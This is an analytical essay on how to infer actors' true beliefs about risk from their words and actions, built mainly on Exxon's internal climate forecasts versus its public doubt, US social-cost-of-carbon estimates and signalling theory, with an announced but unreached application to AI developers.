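# Stated and revealed beliefs about risk: what Exxon and national climate pledges teach about reading AI developers and governments

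## What words and actions can show about belief in a risk

Companies and governments often know more than the public about dangers their own activities create. Observers can judge how seriously they take such a danger from their words and their conduct. An actor's stated belief is what it says publicly about how likely and how bad a harm is. Its revealed belief is what an observer infers it believes from its actions, spending or plans.

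An actor's words and actions on a risk can differ in either direction. In an inverse gap, the actor privately believes in more danger than it admits in public. Exxon's scientists, for example, projected global warming accurately while the company told the public that the science was too uncertain. In an ordinary gap, the actor states more concern than its conduct shows, as when governments promise to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and then emit more than they promised. Similar questions now arise about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and about governments that speak of catastrophic risk from AI. The climate record is older and much better documented, so it is useful for learning what conclusions such evidence can support.

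### Why conduct alone does not disclose belief

Spending alone may not show what an organization believes about a risk. Economists have long used revealed preference analysis to infer what people want from what they choose, and this works well when people know what each option will bring. Under uncertainty, a choice depends on both what a person wants and what that person expects, and *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) points out that the same choice can fit many combinations of the two.

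One of his illustrations is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers another player part of a sum of money; the other player accepts the split, or rejects it and both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer, with two possible motives and three possible expectations about which offers will succeed. For a pot of $12, his formulas give these offers:

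| The proposer's motive | Expects even a tiny offer to succeed half the time, and an even split always | Expects a tiny offer to fail, and an even split always to succeed | Expects a tiny offer to fail, and only the whole pot to be sure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money only | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Both players' money equally | $6 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer $6. An experimenter who sees an even split cannot tell a fair-minded proposer from a selfish one who fears rejection.

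Manski's other case, the choice to stay in education, is closer to climate policy. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them, and a researcher assumes that they take it into account, the researcher may wrongly conclude that students do not care about earnings. Observers can make the same mistake about a government that does little about warming. If they assume that ministers accept the science, they will conclude that ministers don't care, and if they assume that ministers care, they will conclude that ministers don't accept the science. The inaction fits either explanation, and it also fits a third, that ministers accept the science and care but lack the money, votes or legal power to act.

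### A condition for acting

A simple inequality keeps these ingredients apart. An actor that weighs costs against expected losses will pay to reduce a risk when

p × L × s × e > c

Here p is the probability the actor assigns to the harm, L is the total loss to everyone if it happens, and pL is the expected loss. The share s is the part of that loss the actor bears or chooses to count, so it is larger for a government that cares about foreigners than for one that does not. The fraction e is how much of the risk the actor removes by acting alone. The term c is what the actor gives up by acting, less any benefit unrelated to the risk. A country that builds wind farms mainly to import less gas may have a c near zero, in which case its wind farms are weak evidence of how it views climate risk.

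Only p is a belief about how likely the harm is. L is partly a belief about how bad the harm would be, but it also depends on how much weight the actor gives to losses decades away. An observer can usually see c and whether the actor paid it, but has to guess the rest.

The inferred probability depends heavily on the guesses for s and e. Suppose a harm would cost the world $1 trillion, an actor would bear 10% of that (s), and it could remove 5% of the risk (e) by acting alone, at a cost of $1 billion. The actor should pay only if it puts the probability of the harm above 20%. An actor that puts it at 15% will therefore not spend the money. An observer who ignores s and e would divide $1 billion by $1 trillion and conclude that the actor puts the probability below 0.1%.

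The calculation is simpler for carbon dioxide, because analysts can price the damage per tonne. A country that believes each tonne does $200 of damage worldwide, and that bears 10% of that damage (s = 0.1), will pay at most $20 to avoid a tonne. The $200 is multiplied only by s because it already combines p, L and e: it is the expected damage prevented by avoiding one tonne. An observer who reads the $20 as the country's belief about worldwide damage will underestimate that belief by a factor of ten.

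If there are ten such countries and avoiding a tonne of emissions costs each of them $50, none will do it alone, because each would save itself only $20 of damage. Yet if each avoids one tonne, the ten together prevent $2,000 of damage, and each gains $200, or $150 after its costs. Any one country would do better still by emitting while the other nine cut, because it would gain $180 and spend nothing. This is free-riding, which means leaving others to bear the cost of reducing a shared risk while enjoying the benefit. All ten countries can honestly say they believe a tonne does the full $200 of damage, and still emit. Their inaction is evidence about s and the lack of an enforceable agreement, but only weak evidence about p.

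The inequality simplifies by treating a small chance of ruin like a moderate loss that is certain, and by assuming that somebody in the organisation does the calculation. Its values may also differ a good deal between an AI developer and a country, which matters for much of the later comparison.

### Two official prices for the same tonne

The factor of ten above is invented, but the United States government has published a similar pair of real numbers for the social cost of carbon. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) defines this as the monetary value of the net harm to society from emitting one metric ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. Federal agencies have used it to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost.

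Under President Obama, an interagency working group estimated the social cost of carbon by counting damage worldwide. In March 2017, President Trump issued an executive order in which he disbanded the group, withdrew its estimates and told agencies to follow general guidance that focuses on costs and benefits to Americans. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compares the global and domestic estimates. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the global estimate was $50 and the domestic estimate $7, in 2018 dollars and at the same 3% discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future losses. For 2050, the estimates were $82 and $11. EPA calculated both sets with the same three economic models.

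In the inequality, officials had changed s from 1 to about one seventh. A rule that cost $20 for each tonne it avoided would pass on climate benefits alone with s at 1 and fail with s at one seventh, though nobody had revised the estimate of how much damage a tonne does. EPA's analysis of its 2019 repeal of the Clean Power Plan, the Obama-era limits on power plants, shows that the estimate hadn't changed. EPA used the domestic figure in the main calculation and the global one in a side check. According to GAO, the global figure was $55 to $66 a tonne for emissions from 2025 to 2035, the same range that the disbanded group had published. An observer who inferred officials' belief about damage from the main figure would have underestimated it by a factor of about seven, even though the correct figure was in the same document.

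The one-seventh share is uncertain, and the true American share could be larger. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Didn’t Use Best Available Science to Estimate the Costs*, the National Academies of Sciences objected that nobody had designed or calibrated the models to produce a figure for one country. The working group had also argued for counting everyone's losses because American emissions do damage abroad and the United States cannot solve the problem alone. The second reason is the problem the ten countries face. If each government counts only its own losses, each does too little even by its own standards.

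The price also depends on the discount rate. The officials who narrowed the count to domestic damage also replaced discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5% with 3 and 7%, which lowers the price further by giving future losses less weight. For a tonne emitted in 2020, *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*, which gives the agency's revised global estimates from 2023, lists $120 at a 2.5% rate, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. An official who moves from the first rate to the last nearly triples the price without changing any belief about climate damage. Even the higher figures may be lower than what EPA believes, since it acknowledged that damages missing from the models count as zero and that the estimates are probably too low.

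### Cheap talk and costly signals

Because conduct is so hard to read, Manski proposed surveying people about the probabilities they hold and combining the answers with their choices. He asked about job loss and future income, among other things, and for most of the article he assumed that the answers accurately described people's beliefs. Workers have little reason to mislead a survey about their chance of losing a job, but an oil company that describes climate science to the public, or a government that announces its concern at a summit, has more at stake in what it says.

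A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true, but it can still carry information. Crawford and Sobel (1982, *Strategic Information Transmission*) modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They found that the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the truth.

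An example with invented numbers shows why. A company knows how dangerous its product is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator, who thinks every value equally likely, wants rules exactly as strict as the danger, while the company always wants them 0.1 looser. If the regulator took exact reports at face value, a company whose product is at 0.5 would report 0.4, so a regulator who expects this won't trust the numbers. The company can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets the rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A company at exactly 0.7 would like rules at 0.6, which is equally far from both, so a company on either side of the line gains nothing by lying. If the company wanted rules 0.25 looser, the regulator could learn nothing from what it said.

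How much a statement can reveal therefore depends on how far the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the two share the same interests, but it is uninformative when their interests are directly opposed. This is a good reason to give more weight to what a company's scientists write for their managers than to what the company tells the public, at least where the scientists and managers want the same thing. Lying is also rarely free of consequences. A company that lies to investors, for example, risks a lawsuit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, and most corporate and official statements presumably fall somewhere between them.

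A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for an actor that did not hold the belief it conveys. Suppose a reputation for taking a risk seriously is worth $10 million to a company. If a safety measure would cost an unbeliever $15 million, but a believer only $4 million after subtracting the losses it expects to avoid, only the believer will adopt it. If the unbeliever's cost is $8 million, both will adopt it, so adopting the measure does not show that a company believes in the risk, even though the measure is expensive.

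*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished two ways for a state's leaders to send costly signals. They can sink costs up front, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added costs that fall due later whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a military base, and costs that the signaller pays now and can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, recoverable costs raised credibility even when they were small. The other three kinds raised it sharply when the cost was high but had no effect when it was low.

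Politicians seem to read signals this way too. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a leader's resolve. These experiments measure whether signals persuade observers, but they don't test whether the observers are right.

A national climate pledge looks like a government's attempt to tie its own hands, but the evidence on whether this works is discouraging. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that domestic audiences rarely punish leaders for backing down, as the theory requires, and that when they do, they usually wanted the tough policy in the first place. The paper is about military threats, but the same worry applies to climate pledges, which are credible signals only to the extent that someone will punish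 the government for breaking them.

The leaders in Fearon's account are trying to convey how much they care about an outcome. A costly act also shows at best that p × L × s × e exceeds c, which does not isolate p. An actor that would bear a large share of the loss may take costly action against a danger it thinks unlikely.

### Whose belief counts

Within a company or state, the scientists who estimate a risk, the executives or ministers who decide what to do about it, and the officials who draft the public statement may hold three different views. The discussion so far has simplified this by treating each company or state as a single mind.

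The social cost of carbon shows this within a single agency. GAO records that EPA produced the global estimates under one president's guidance and the domestic ones under another's. It would be odd to say that the agency believed in $50 of damage and then in $7, because its economists ran the models as the White House instructed. Those instructions have since changed again. EPA went back to the working group's approach in 2021 and published its higher estimates in 2023. The second Trump administration has told agencies to leave climate damages out of their analyses unless the law requires them, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*.

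In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for nearly all federal climate regulation under the Clean Air Act (Daly, 2026, *Trump’s EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change*). The rule describes the repeal as "a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis" (quoted in E&E News, *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*). On that account the agency changed its reading of a statute, so although the repeal can look like disbelief, it is poor evidence of what the agency's scientists think about warming. It is better evidence of the administration's preferences.

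Companies raise the same difficulty, and fewer of their records are published. If Exxon's executives read their scientists' forecasts, accepted them and then approved statements of doubt, the inverse gap is between what the executives believed and what they said. If they read the forecasts and thought them wrong, or if the forecasts never got past a research manager, the public was still misinformed, but the charge against the executives is different. It is impossible to tell from the forecasts alone which of these happened. That requires evidence of who received them, what those people wrote in reply, and whether the company's planners used the same numbers when they decided where to drill.

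## Exxon's warming projections and its public doubt, 1977–2014

Much of what outsiders know about Exxon's private view of climate change comes from the company's own files. In 2015 reporters at Inside Climate News, a non-profit news organisation, published internal Exxon documents going back to the 1970s. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, posted many of them on its website and challenged people to read them all and make up their own minds.

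Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared what the company wrote about warming in private with what it wrote in public. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked the company's forecasts against the temperatures that followed.

### What Exxon's scientists told their managers

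In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the Exxon Corporation Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. According to Supran and colleagues, he showed a graph of projected warming from carbon dioxide that would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Before presenting his results, he stressed the shortcomings of climate models.

Exxon's staff developed both the warning and the caveats over the next few years. In a 1979 internal study, they wrote that the "most widely held theory" was that burning fossil fuels was raising carbon dioxide levels and would warm the planet. They wrote that present trends would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", but also that there was "great uncertainty" in the models. They concluded that if emissions had to be limited, the world could not use much of its coal, or possibly of its other fossil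 fuels.

Exxon Research and Engineering ran three major projects on global warming from about 1979 to 1982. Supran and Oreskes found several motives for this research in the company's internal papers. In a 1978 memo, staff promised that it would have "great public relations value". In a 1980 communications plan, they noted that governments might limit fossil fuel burning to control carbon dioxide, and in a 1981 review they wrote that Exxon needed to understand the federal research programme for its own planning. Managers evidently thought regulation likely enough to prepare for. But research was cheap compared with selling less oil, so the spending is weak evidence of how much damage they expected from the warming itself.

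The most detailed of these documents is a 1982 primer on the "CO2 'Greenhouse' Effect" by M. B. Glaser. The research arm circulated it widely among Exxon's managers and marked it as proprietary. Glaser's best estimate was that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1°C. He listed "potentially catastrophic events" to consider, such as the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, which would raise the sea by about five metres and flood Florida and Washington. He wrote that preventing the greenhouse effect would require major cuts in fossil fuel use.

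He also wrote that there was not yet unambiguous evidence that the Earth was warming, and that scientists would probably not detect any warming before 1995. He considered it premature to change energy use amid so much uncertainty, because doing so would harm the world's economies. A manager could therefore have accepted everything in the primer and still done nothing.

In the same year Roger Cohen, a research manager, described the science more firmly in an internal letter. He wrote that Exxon's results were "in accord with the scientific consensus" on carbon dioxide and climate, and subject to the same uncertainties. He reported unanimous agreement among scientists that a warming of about 3°C (±1.5°C) would significantly change the climate, including where rain falls. He also wrote that the research gave Exxon "the credentials required to speak with authority in this area".

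Exxon ended the major projects in its climate programme in the early 1980s amid budget cuts, but continued some climate modelling on a smaller scale. In 1984 its research arm described its aims as keeping a scientific presence, supporting selected work elsewhere and following new developments. Haroon Kheshgi, who joined in 1986, became the company's main climate scientist and co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications that Supran and Oreskes examined. ExxonMobil claimed in 2015 that two of the three early projects had nothing to do with carbon dioxide emissions, but Supran and Oreskes found internal documents that contradict this. The cuts are weak evidence about belief, since a company short of money may end research whether or not its managers accept the results.

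### How accurate the forecasts were

Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for forecasts that projected both temperature and the carbon dioxide levels driving it over time. They found 12 such documents from 1977 to 2003, seven internal memos and five publications. Some contained high, middle and low scenarios for carbon dioxide, and counting each scenario separately gave 16 projections.

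Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, 11 of them with academic co-authors. They apparently worked alone on the twelfth, the forecast in Glaser's primer, which came out of a technology forecasting exercise by Exxon's Corporate Planning Department. They took the other four projections from outside research.

The first test compared rates of warming. For each projection, the researchers fitted a straight line to the forecast temperatures from the year of publication to 2019, or to the end of the forecast if that came earlier, and another to the observed temperatures. They called the projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the slopes included zero. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. Two of the others forecast too much warming and four too little.

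Three scenarios from one model are hardly independent forecasts, however, so the researchers also counted each distinct graph or table once. By that count, 10 of 12 (83%) passed. The study's headline claim that "63 to 83%" of the projections were accurate therefore comes from counting the results of one test in two ways.

A forecast can also fail because its author misjudged future emissions, even if the model of the climate was right. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of extra trapped heat, which scientists measure in watts per square metre. When carbon dioxide rises from c₀ to c₁, the extra heat is

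5.35 × ln(c₁ / c₀)

and a doubling adds about 3.7 watts. Dividing the warming by the extra heat and multiplying by 3.7 gives the warming per doubling.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scientist forecast 0.9°C of warming because she expected carbon dioxide to rise from 340 to 450 parts per million. It reached only 410, and the world warmed by 0.6°C, so her forecast was 50% too high. But the rise she assumed would trap 1.5 watts of extra heat per square metre, and the actual rise trapped 1.0, so her forecast and the observations both imply about 2.2°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. Her forecast was too high because she overestimated the rise in carbon dioxide, not how strongly the climate responds to it. On this measure, 12 of the 16 projections passed, as did 9 of the 12 graphs and tables (75% in both cases).

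Both tests are easier to pass for a forecaster who admits to more uncertainty. The two graphs that failed the first one had no error bars at all. So the researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its typical error with that of a forecast of no change:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of a no-change forecast)

If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, a forecast of 0.24°C has one-fifth the error of a forecast of no change, so it scores 80%. A forecast of 0.40°C scores zero, and higher forecasts score below zero.

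| Forecasts | Skill on temperature over time | Skill on warming per unit of extra heat |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 that company scientists reported | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 from models they built or ran | 72% | 75% |
| 18 academic and government projections, 1970–2007 | 69% | 69% |
| James Hansen's three scenarios, 1988 | 38–66% | 28–81% |

On the first measure, the oil company's average beat all three of the projections that Hansen, a NASA scientist, presented to the US Congress in 1988. The 18 projections are a fairer comparison because they cover the whole field, and against them the company's scientists look about as good as everybody else. The company's scientists forecast an average of 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, and the 18 projections averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C. Two of the 18 are also among the projections that company scientists reported, but leaving these out barely changes the result.

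The accuracy of individual projections matters for judging what Exxon's executives knew, and it varied more than the averages show. The earliest projection, which Black presented to the Management Committee in 1977, was the worst of the 16. It forecast too much warming, and the whole uncertainty range for its skill score was below zero. Managers in 1982 saw a much better forecast, by Glaser, which scored 82% but narrowly failed the consistency test.

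A high score doesn't prove knowledge either, because a lucky guess would score as well as a sound model, and nobody in 1982 could check a forecast against the next 37 years of temperatures. Better evidence of what the scientists knew is that their results agreed with those of outsiders, and that Cohen told his colleagues so at the time. Their stated uncertainty of ±21% was also close to the ±16% stated by academics, and it ruled out zero human-caused warming. In ten internal reports and one paper between 1979 and 1985, company scientists estimated when that warming would stand out from natural variation. Their middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, announced that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

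### What the companies told the public

Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, gave newspaper readers a different account through advertorials, which are advertisements written like editorials, and regularly bought space for them on the opinion page of *The New York Times*. Each cost roughly $31,000 in 2016 dollars and could reach millions of readers, whereas other researchers had cited the typical peer-reviewed paper by company scientists only 21 times. In a review of its public affairs work, Mobil (1981) noted that the newspaper's editorials had moved towards its positions over the years, but conceded that it couldn't prove the advertisements were the reason.

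Supran and Oreskes coded 187 documents by whether each accepted that global warming is real and human-caused, expressed doubt about it, or did both. One of them coded everything, and both independently coded a sample of 36, agreeing on a document's overall position 89% of the time. They treated doubt about whether the world was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt about the human cause up to 1995, because the IPCC reached those conclusions in those years. The percentages below are shares of the documents that took a position.

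| Type of document | Coded | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Expressed doubt, alone or mixed with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% | 17% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Other publications and speeches | 47 | 35 | 66% | 34% |
| *New York Times* advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 88% |

Of those 26 advertorials, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. In 64% of all the advertorials, the companies also suggested that limiting warming might be impossible or cost more than it was worth. Company scientists expressed that view in only 3% of the peer-reviewed publications.

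The 80% for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17% accept human-caused warming without expressing doubt, 61% mix acceptance with doubt, and 22% express only doubt. Most of these documents date from before 1990, when scientists had good reason to hedge. Even without the allowance, Exxon discussed both sides internally, while its advertisements gave the public only the doubt.

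The advertisements were often blunt. "The science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action", Mobil told readers in 1997, two years after the IPCC announced that it could detect a human influence on the climate. In a 2000 advertorial, ExxonMobil printed a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea that made the recent human contribution to warming look small. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who produced the data, called this use of it "very misleading", because the Sargasso Sea does not represent the whole planet.

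In an internal 1988 Exxon memo, J. M. Carlson set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions regarding the potential enhanced greenhouse effect". That emphasis was not false in 1988, two years before the first IPCC report, but it became misleading as the evidence grew and the message stayed the same.

Lee Raymond, who ran Exxon and then ExxonMobil, repeated the message himself. In 1997 he questioned whether the Earth was really warming and recalled that some of "today's prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Exxon's own scientist had predicted warming when he briefed its Management Committee in 1977. In 1999 Raymond said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation", although his company had been building such models for well over a decade. In 2002 he said that ExxonMobil did not believe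 anyone had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. The year before, Kheshgi had co-written the IPCC summary that attributed most of the past 50 years' warming to human activities.

The statements of his successor, Rex Tillerson, were more mixed. In 2012 he accepted that rising carbon dioxide would warm the planet but said the size of the effect was very hard to predict. Glaser's range for a doubling of carbon dioxide had also been wide, so until then Tillerson was not far from the company's scientists. But in 2013 he called the models "not competent" and said the principal drivers of climate change were uncertain. In 2015 he said nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million would differ from the climate at 450. Under Exxon's 1982 projection, the world would be 1.3°C warmer at 600 than at 450.

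### Whose doubt was it?

ExxonMobil replied to the 2017 study in the journal that had published it. Swarup, the company's vice president for research and development, wrote the reply, *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he objected that the study attributed Mobil's public statements to Exxon and then compared them with Exxon's private documents. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so before then Exxon's scientists could accept a theory that Mobil's advertisements disputed without either company contradicting itself.

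Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that they had named the right company in the citation for every advertorial, and that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both its parent companies. Swarup still had a point, because inherited responsibility may determine who should answer for the advertisements today but has no bearing on whether Exxon's public statements in 1997 contradicted what it believed.

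Supran and Oreskes dealt with it better in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)'*, also from 2020, which looked at the three companies separately. The merged company is the clearest case. They found that between 2000 and 2004, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position expressed doubt, while the company's scientists were publishing papers that took human-caused warming for granted.

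Exxon also expressed doubt under its own name before it merged with Mobil. In a 1996 publication it called the idea that fossil fuels affect the climate an "unproven theory", and Raymond was Exxon's chief executive when he brought up the ice age in 1997. (Supran and colleagues mistakenly call him Mobil's chief executive in their 2023 study.) The gap between Exxon's projections and its public statements therefore doesn't depend on Mobil's advertisements.

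There is less evidence of Mobil's private view than of Exxon's. In a 1983 status report, Mobil's staff passed on estimates that a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C and, if the ice melted, raise the sea by 15 to 20 feet. They also warned that the government might restrict fossil fuels. In the early 1990s Mobil gave Columbia University $25,000 a year for climate modelling, partly so that its scientists could learn from leading experts. Mobil clearly had access to mainstream science while attacking that science in the newspapers. But the 1983 staff described what some scientists thought and noted "considerable scientific uncertainty", which is weaker evidence of the company's beliefs than Cohen's statement that Exxon's research agreed with the consensus.

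### The sample and the coding

Swarup also complained that the 2017 study covered less than 3% of Mobil's and ExxonMobil's advertorials in *The New York Times*, and that the environmental group Greenpeace had picked them. The low percentage matters little, because most of the advertorials had nothing to do with climate. Greenpeace's selection is more worrying, because a campaign group has a reason to collect the most embarrassing examples.

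For the addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched a newspaper archive themselves and assembled 1,448 advertisements. From the years in the original study, 39 of these took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused, compared with 26 in the original sample. Of the 39, 72% expressed doubt, down from 81%, and 21% accepted human-caused warming, up from 12%. The original sample therefore leaned slightly towards doubt, but not enough to change the conclusion.

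The advertorials in the wider search also changed in tone. Across all years, only 51% of those that took a position expressed doubt, because from 2005 most accepted human-caused warming. They nearly always did so by implication, describing what ExxonMobil was doing about the "risks" of climate change without stating that people were causing it. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, later examined this language of risk and the company's emphasis on consumers' demand for energy. ExxonMobil never acknowledged a change of mind, and Tillerson was still calling the models incompetent in 2013, but an observer who counted only outright denial would conclude that the company had changed its mind around 2005.

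Finally, Swarup cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in coding texts, who criticised how the study had applied the method. Supran and Oreskes replied that ExxonMobil had hired Neuendorf to write the review for use in litigation, which Swarup's comment did not disclose, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. Those are reasons to read the review sceptically, but they don't answer its criticisms. The high agreement between the study's two coders doesn't fully answer them either, since two people who share a view of ExxonMobil might read an ambiguous sentence the same way. It would be more convincing if coders with no stake in the dispute repeated the study.

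Swarup's objections to the case against ExxonMobil are narrower than The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign* suggests. The article treated his comment as a point-by-point refutation, but according to the reply, he did not challenge the coding of any of the 187 documents or deny that all three companies knew early on that their products could cause dangerous warming.

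### Hidden science, or hidden agreement?

ExxonMobil's main public defence is that it hid nothing. It cites a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists since 1983. Supran and Oreskes largely agree on this point, concluding that the company did not suppress climate science and contributed to it.

The 2023 results support this. Eight of the 16 projections appeared in published work, including the most accurate, which scored 99%. Brian Flannery of Exxon and the academic Martin Hoffert published that projection in a 1985 US Department of Energy report, so an accurate Exxon forecast of global warming was publicly available.

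The public could not see how the company discussed this research in private. The published papers show what individual scientists had found. The internal documents also show that Exxon's managers received the findings, that Cohen described them as the consensus view, and that Carlson proposed to stress the uncertainty anyway. The advertisements were misleading because the companies that ran them had better information than readers did and gave them only the reasons for doubt.

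### Did the executives believe it?

Black briefed the Management Committee in person, Glaser's primer went to managers across the company, and the Corporate Planning Department was involved in its main forecast. This is strong evidence that the research reached managers outside the laboratory. But they may not have been convinced by it, and neither study quotes a reply from an executive who had heard Black or read Glaser.

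A further difficulty is that the internal forecasts run from 1977 to 1985, while most of the public doubt comes from 1989 onwards. Supran and Oreskes note in their addendum that only 4 of the 20 internal documents that take a position fall between 1989 and 2004. One later document, from 2002, contains a complaint that the IPCC was playing down scientific uncertainty, but the 2017 study also cites it as an example of how ExxonMobil addressed government officials, so it may not be evidence of sincere private scepticism. There is almost no record of what executives thought in private during the years when the companies were publishing the most doubt.

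Raymond may therefore have believed what he said. Chief executives sometimes distrust their own experts, particularly when the experts bring bad news for the business. This defence is stronger for his doubts about the models, because whether they were good enough to act on is a matter of judgement, and he was free to disagree with Kheshgi about it. It is weaker for ExxonMobil's claim in 2000, in a report with a preface by Raymond, that scientists did not appear to agree about the effect of fossil fuels. That claim was about other people's opinions, and one of his own scientists was then helping to write the IPCC's summary of them.

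If Raymond believed what he said, there was no inverse gap at the top of the company, but he still told the public that the science was unsettled when Exxon had strong evidence that it was not. Exxon's planners and engineers had money at stake, so how they used climate forecasts is a better guide to what the company as a whole believed.

### The authors' interests

Supran and Oreskes are not neutral observers. Harvard and the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for their 2017 study, and both have since earned fees for speaking and writing about it. Inside Climate News, which broke the story, has received money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. ExxonMobil has portrayed all of this as part of a conspiracy against it. Supran and colleagues disclose in their 2023 paper that he and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against ExxonMobil and other companies, testified at political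 hearings about climate denial and supported campaigns for divestment from fossil fuels.

These interests give more reason to doubt the 2017 coding, which required many small decisions about tone and context, than the 2023 calculations, which a sceptic can repeat from public documents and temperature records. But ExxonMobil supplied 22 of the 32 internal documents and most of the scientific papers. The company presumably has many other documents it hasn't published, and releasing them would help its defence if they showed executives arguing honestly over the science and rejecting it.

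### How long the proof took

Exxon's scientists told their managers from 1977 that fossil fuels would warm the planet, and by 1982 they regarded this as the consensus view. The company's leaders then contradicted them for decades by telling the public that nobody could be sure. The record does not show how much of the science any particular chief executive privately believed.

An unusually diligent reader in 1997 could have spotted part of this by comparing Raymond's speech that year with Flannery's 1985 chapter, or by noticing that an Exxon scientist had contributed to the IPCC's 1995 report. She would have learned that Exxon employed climate scientists who disagreed with its chief executive. But the papers showing that Black had briefed the Management Committee in 1977, and that Carlson had proposed stressing the uncertainty, did not become public until 2015.

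## How oil companies used climate forecasts in their own planning

Oil companies build platforms and pipelines to last for decades, often in places that a warmer climate would change. Their engineers have to decide what sea level, ice and storms to design for, and if they guess wrong, the company loses its own money.

These decisions are better evidence of what a company believes than its refusal to cut output. Even a company certain of severe damage might keep pumping, because it bears only a small share of the loss (s) and stopping would remove only a small share of the risk (e). A rival may sell the oil instead. When the company raises its own platform, s is 1 because it would bear the whole loss, and e is close to 1 if the extra height removes the danger.

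But this kind of protection is often cheap. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an extra metre of height costs $6 million and would prevent $600 million of damage if the sea rose. The extra metre is worth buying if the company thinks the chance of that rise is above 1%. An observer who sees it built can tell that the company did not consider the risk negligible, but not whether it put the chance at 2% or 90%.

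### Platforms and pipelines

*Big Oil braced for global warming while it fought regulations*, a December 2015 Los Angeles Times investigation with Columbia University's journalism school, describes four projects in which oil companies used climate forecasts in their planning.

| Project | Who made the allowance | Size of the allowance | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll gas platform, North Sea, 1989 | Shell | A metre or two, added to a planned height of 30 metres above the sea | Bigger storm waves |
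| Europipe gas pipeline to Germany, 1994 | Engineers working for the owners: Statoil, Shell, Exxon, Conoco and Total | Protection against more frequent storms, size not reported | Winning German approval |
| Sable gas field, Nova Scotia, 1996 | Mobil's engineers, for a project it owned with Shell and Imperial Oil, Exxon's Canadian subsidiary | A sea-level rise of 0.5 metres over 25 years | An environmental assessment for the Canadian government |
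| Mackenzie gas project, northern Canada, early 2000s | Imperial Oil | Warming "generally included in the design calculations", size not reported | A government requirement to consider climate change |

Sable is the most striking case because, a year after its engineers wrote the half-metre into their specifications, Mobil told newspaper readers that scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would rise at all. But the half-metre looks more like a safety margin than a best forecast, since over 25 years it is two centimetres a year, several times faster than the world's seas were rising. Mobil's executives may never have discussed the figure. Bassem Eid, whose firm Mobil had hired to carry out the environmental assessment, said he had used "the engineering standards of the day", and the builders of a bridge to Prince Edward Island were also considering climate change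 at about the same time.

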